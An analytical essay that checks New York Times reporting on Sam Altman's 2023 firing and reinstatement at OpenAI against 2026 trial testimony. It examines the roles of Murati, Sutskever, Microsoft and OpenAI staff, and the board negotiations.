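Hayden Field of The Verge, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, described a trial exhibit dated 30 September 2022 that fits the Times's description of Murati's private memo to Altman. Murati complained of "constant panic" that produced "chaos and churn", and of priorities and staff that kept shifting. She asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly because she didn't want to hear of them from other people. She also wrote that OpenAI's most cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman thought it didn't matter how they got there.

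Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quoted a filing by Musk's lawyers that may explain the pressure. They wrote that Microsoft had made $100 million in revenue a condition of its next $10 billion. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related", which suggests that her complaint was not another case of safety against commerce. She wanted Altman to lead with clarity and not undermine her ability to do her job.

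Murati's video testimony, which the jury saw on 6 May 2026, closely matches what the Times had reported two years earlier. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Isaac, who had shared the byline on the March story, posted notes on her testimony, which Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026) reproduced. When asked whether she had found Altman honest with her by the fall of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "not always." She said yes when asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against one another.

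Murati's version of how she came to talk to the board is harder to test. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time" and that he got most of his evidence from her. He thought it likely that he had shown her the finished memo, but he didn't definitely remember doing so. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. It is therefore hard to believe that Murati only answered the board's questions, though she could have complained about Altman at length, and even discussed his removal, without asking for it. The Times was right that her role was important, but the evidence doesn't show that she wanted the directors to fire Altman. She did know beforehand that they were going to. Brockman wrote in a public timeline that November that she had found out the night before. According to the December reconstruction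 in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, she phoned Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, minutes before the announcement to tell him it was coming.

### Why Sutskever changed his mind

On Sunday 19 November, Brockman's wife, Anna, found Sutskever at OpenAI's office, where he had officiated at the Brockmans' wedding in 2019. Metz and colleagues reported that she urged him to reverse course and that he signed the staff's letter hours later. At 5:15 on Monday morning he posted on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions."

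The Times never showed that her plea had changed his mind, though readers could easily conclude that it had. In the December version, she was in tears and tugged at his arm, and he "stood stone-faced".

Sutskever gave a different reason under oath. In an extract of his testimony that Heath published, he said he had withdrawn his support for the firing "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". He had badly misjudged how the staff would react. The Wall Street Journal had reported that he expected them to cheer, but he corrected this in his deposition, saying he had expected them not to "feel strongly either way". He also opposed the proposed merger with Anthropic and was "very unhappy" when he learned about it that weekend. The proposal may have made the alternatives to Altman look worse, though he didn't give it as a reason for changing sides.

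Money is another possible explanation for Sutskever's reversal. Heath reported that Sutskever had about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time. The figure comes from texts between Altman, Nadella and Lightcap about the cost of moving the staff to Microsoft. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity, but his lawyer told him not to say what he had thought it was worth. At the trial he put his stake at about $7 billion. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These interests give him a reason to present his reversal as a rescue, but they also make his testimony against Altman more credible, since he had little to gain from damaging the head of a company in which he held billions.

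Sutskever publicly regretted what the board had done, but he has not withdrawn the main charges. He could believe that Altman lied and still prefer him to the company's collapse. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes him as telling the court, "I felt like I put my life into it," and reports him saying that he hadn't wanted OpenAI to be destroyed. He left in 2024 to start another AI company, and a lawyer for OpenAI told the court that he had been estranged from Altman and Brockman ever since the firing.

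### Why Murati helped to bring Altman back

Murati changed sides faster than Sutskever did. On Saturday, a day after the board made her interim chief executive, she joined Altman's supporters at his house and told the board that she could no longer do the job, according to the December reconstruction.

Field counted 78 text messages between Murati and Altman over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. Around 2:30 a.m. Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." She told him the directors had walked her through "all the reasons and the issues with you". As interim chief, she had already rehired him, and she assured him that D'Angelo knew. She was also the first to sign the staff's letter, which criticized the board for replacing her as interim chief, though she had told the directors she wouldn't stay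 in the post.

Murati has since explained her actions much as Sutskever did. In testimony recorded by Robertson and colleagues, she said OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a trustworthy or transparent process. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), she said at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would very likely have broken up if she had not acted quickly.

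Nobody can test that claim, and Murati herself contributed to the danger. OpenAI was at risk largely because its staff were threatening to leave, and her name was at the top of the threat. But she didn't create the danger alone, since the executives had already threatened to resign on the day of the firing. Her objection to the process is also reasonable, since even Sutskever later called it rushed. She still criticized Altman's management, testifying that after his return he continued to tell people what they wanted to hear and put off controversial decisions.

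Toner is much less forgiving of Murati. She testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." According to Toner, Murati would serve as interim chief only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling the staff that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor.

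"Passive" doesn't describe Murati well, since she rehired the chief executive the board had just fired and spent a night texting him about his return. Toner makes a better point about what Murati left unsaid. The staff were demanding to know why Altman had gone, and the directors, on legal advice, had limited what they could say. Murati knew at least some of the reasons because she had supplied them. If she had told her colleagues so that weekend, some of them might have hesitated before signing the letter, although many also had money and loyalty at stake. They learned of her part in the firing from the Times, more than three months after Altman had returned.

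## How did Microsoft and OpenAI's staff get the decision reversed?

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. *OpenAI Staff Threatens Exodus, Jeopardizing Company's Future* (Metz, Mickle and Isaac, 2023) described Microsoft's stake as essentially 49 percent. Toner testified that the directors took no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers before they fired Altman, according to courtroom notes by Lopatto (2026) of The Verge. The directors reinstated him four days after the firing, after Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI and nearly all the staff had threatened to accept.

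### A few minutes' warning

According to the December reconstruction in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Kevin Scott took Murati's warning call at Microsoft and had someone fetch Nadella from a meeting. After Murati failed to explain the firing, Nadella phoned D'Angelo and asked what Altman could have done to make the board act so abruptly, and whether it was anything nefarious. D'Angelo said it was not, but otherwise spoke in generalities.

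The court record supports the parts of this account that it covers. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from *Musk v. Altman* and reported that Microsoft learned of the firing 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Scott wrote to colleagues that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". Nadella testified in May 2026 that he found out when someone pulled him out of a meeting, according to The Wealth Advisor.

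D'Angelo's answer seems to have been honest, but it hurt the board. The Times reported that by Saturday Nadella was confident Altman had committed no malfeasance, and that he gave Altman Microsoft's backing.

Nadella also had strong commercial reasons to step in. He testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" by leaving much of the core development to it, GeekWire reported from the trial. Planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). A mass departure from OpenAI would have threatened both the development work and the return, whether or not Altman had lied to his board.

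### Nadella's "one idea"

The Times reported in December that Nadella suggested on Saturday 18 November that Altman could join Microsoft. The trial exhibits include texts the two men exchanged that day. At 7:42 a.m. Pacific time, Nadella asked Altman if he was free, and Altman replied that he was on a call with the board. "Call when done," Nadella wrote. "I have one idea." At 8:25 p.m. Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Altman answered "kk." Smith already had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and the company could file them as soon as the Washington state office opened on Monday.

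Altman went into Sunday's talks knowing that Microsoft was ready to hire him. The Times's December story got this right, describing him as having two options from Saturday on: negotiate his return, or take OpenAI's talent to Microsoft. The paper's headline at the time, *Microsoft Hires Sam Altman Hours After OpenAI Rejects His Return*, could easily make the hiring look like a quick response to the failure of those talks.

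Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing it to a competitor would have been worse. He estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would have cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. He told the jury, "We wanted to hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

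He was also careful not to present the move as final. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that he said in interviews on Monday that he did not know who would be running OpenAI the next morning, and that he would back Altman at either company. The New York Times wrote that day that Altman had "wound up joining Microsoft", which was too definite. Microsoft never carried out the plan, because Altman was back at OpenAI within days.

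### The staff letter

OpenAI's staff threatened to leave before Microsoft publicly offered them anything. On the afternoon of the firing, the executives told the directors they would all quit unless the board resigned that night. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would quit.

But employees who quit might have lost both a salary and a large payout. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Microsoft removed much of that risk. "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees," the staff wrote in their letter. The Daily Beast quoted the letter and an Axios report that Microsoft had set aside space in LinkedIn's San Francisco offices. The $25 billion estimate included the cost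 of matching the employees' unvested equity.

The offer also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. If the staff left, the board would control a company with few people to run it, while the same researchers continued their work at Microsoft, where the board had no authority. Firing Altman would then have moved the work from a nonprofit's control to a corporation that answers to shareholders. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). The order of events supports her account, though it also suits her to blame Microsoft's money for the board's defeat.

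Stories from that week give different numbers of signatures mainly because people kept signing all through Monday 20 November. Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns* repeated WIRED's early count of 490, and PYMNTS reported more than 500. McKay updated his article, *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, with more than 650 at 11:45 a.m., more than 700 at 2:11 p.m. and 737 just before 7 p.m. The Financial Times reported 747 by the end of the day, 97 percent of the 770 employees. The Times's "more than 700 of its 770 employees" was therefore correct but slightly out of date, and its reporters still used the figure in December. When Metz and colleagues wrote on 21 November of "nearly all of OpenAI's 800 employees", they were probably rounding up.

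The 747 signatures on the letter don't show that 747 employees were ready to move to Microsoft. Business Insider later spoke to current and former employees who had little wish to work there because they thought the company slow and bureaucratic, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). A former employee called the threat to leave a bluff, and others said they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech's summary of the same report. The Times was wise to write that the signers "may leave", since the letter itself referred to jobs at Microsoft "should we choose to join".

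On Monday night a person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that the directors were prepared to test whether employees would carry out their threat to quit. That was dangerous because the board could have lost most of its researchers even if few of them wanted to work for Microsoft. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was offering to match OpenAI researchers' pay, and other AI companies were approaching them too.

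### Altman's friends

On the day of the firing, the news reached a private WhatsApp group of more than 100 chief executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, contacted Altman, who was considering starting a new company. Chesky and the investor Ron Conway argued against this, and Chesky told Altman to "fight back at least a little more", according to the December story.

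The supporters who came to Altman's house the next day set up laptops in his kitchen and living room and lobbied the directors from there. Altman posted on X that he loved OpenAI's employees, and dozens of them replied with coloured hearts, an early public sign to the board that they supported him. By Sunday he was confident enough to tell the directors that everyone would leave unless they resigned by 10 a.m., but they ignored the deadline.

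Investors also made threats. Some considered legal action against the board, and some considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, which would have made it harder for the company to raise money. A person familiar with the discussions described the possible write-down to the South China Morning Post, in *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Customers were getting nervous too. Gaurav Oberoi, the founder of Lexion, a start-up that built contract software on OpenAI's models, told the Times that he would build the same features on Anthropic's models so that he could switch quickly.

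Some of the pressure was more personal. At 4:30 on Monday morning, a frightened employee phoned D'Angelo and told him the company would collapse unless he left the board within 30 minutes. He didn't leave, and he was still a director when Nadella testified in May 2026.

### The bargaining

From Saturday, the board was willing to discuss Altman's return, but it wanted new directors who could control him. Both sides soon accepted Bret Taylor, who then helped them negotiate. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo spent Sunday in online meetings while Altman waited at OpenAI's office for an announcement that he was back. The directors his side proposed included Penny Pritzker, a former commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, who had founded the software company VMware. The two sides couldn't agree on the other new directors, on whether Altman should return to the board, or on whether a law firm should review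 his leadership.

That evening the directors appointed Emmett Shear instead. He had publicly favoured developing AI slowly and safely, which may have appealed to them but was unlikely to win over a staff that wanted Altman. Only about a dozen employees came to his first meeting, and others answered the announcement with middle-finger emojis. On Monday he promised an independent investigation of the firing and said real progress might take more than a month, but he lost the job before a month had passed.

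The talks began to progress again on Tuesday, when D'Angelo suggested Lawrence Summers to Altman. Summers spoke to D'Angelo, Altman and Nadella, and said he wanted to be sure he could act as a broker. According to the Times, Altman liked the idea, and Summers's arrival led him to give up his demand for a board seat and accept an investigation.

Altman sounded less pleased in his texts to Microsoft that day. Smith warned him that Summers was "so mercurial" and that his future would depend on Summers. Altman replied that he would accept it and added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He may have been complaining about the terms rather than Summers, in which case the Times's version could still be right. He then asked Microsoft's executives, "can you guys live with it?", and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

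The directors won some concessions in the deal. Neither Altman nor Brockman returned to the board, Altman had to submit to the investigation that WilmerHale later carried out, and D'Angelo kept his seat although the staff had demanded that he resign. In exchange, the directors reversed the firing, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Microsoft later got a nonvoting observer at board meetings.

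### Who had the upper hand?

The Times concluded from the affair in December that the technology elite of Silicon Valley and "deep-pocketed corporate interests" would steer the development of AI. Altman's own remarks give this some support. In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, he said the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a kind of governance failure, according to California Insider.

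By Sunday evening, Altman had the support of Nadella, several investors and many influential friends, but their lobbying wasn't enough and the board still turned him down. Over the next day, Microsoft made its offer public and nearly all the staff, including Sutskever, signed the letter. Microsoft's money mattered most because it gave employees an easier way to leave, and the board could not survive their departure.

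Once the board was ready to settle, Microsoft had more direct influence. In the texts of 21 November, which GeekWire later obtained with most of the names restored, Scott gave Greene a "strong strong no", although Altman's side had suggested her two days earlier. Nadella admitted in court that he had opposed her and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Microsoft had less success with the candidates it proposed. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that it had suggested 13 or 14 people and that OpenAI picked none of them at first. He said Microsoft had no recourse if OpenAI ignored its suggestions.

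Microsoft was a defendant in the case, accused of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose, so Nadella had good reason to play down his power. He was right that Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it did have contractual rights. An OpenAI memo from 2019 gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions", including any merger. If those terms still applied in 2023, the directors would probably have needed Microsoft's consent for the merger with Anthropic they discussed that weekend.

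The main rival explanation is that the board lost because it would not explain the firing. Nadella told the court that he never got a specific reason for it, suspected "jealousies", and thought it was "amateur city". On Sunday night the directors told the staff, in a memo seen by The New York Times, that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their supervision of him, but they still gave no example. Their lawyer's advice to say little may have protected them from a lawsuit, but by then they were losing control of the company.

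A fuller explanation from the board might not have moved Nadella, because he had an investment to protect. It would have had a better chance of persuading the staff, especially on Friday, before Microsoft offered them jobs and hundreds of their colleagues publicly took a side. Many would still have had reasons to back Altman, since they had shares to sell and liked him as chief executive. But the board needed to persuade only enough of them to keep OpenAI running, and it gave them almost no reason to doubt him. Its silence probably did as much as Microsoft's money to make the revolt nearly unanimous. The Times described that silence in detail but left its effect on the staff out of its conclusion.

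The Times's conclusion is most persuasive about the choice of new directors. A former software executive and a former Treasury secretary replaced Toner and McCauley, who had both worked on AI policy. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his own candidates had a background in safety, he said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".
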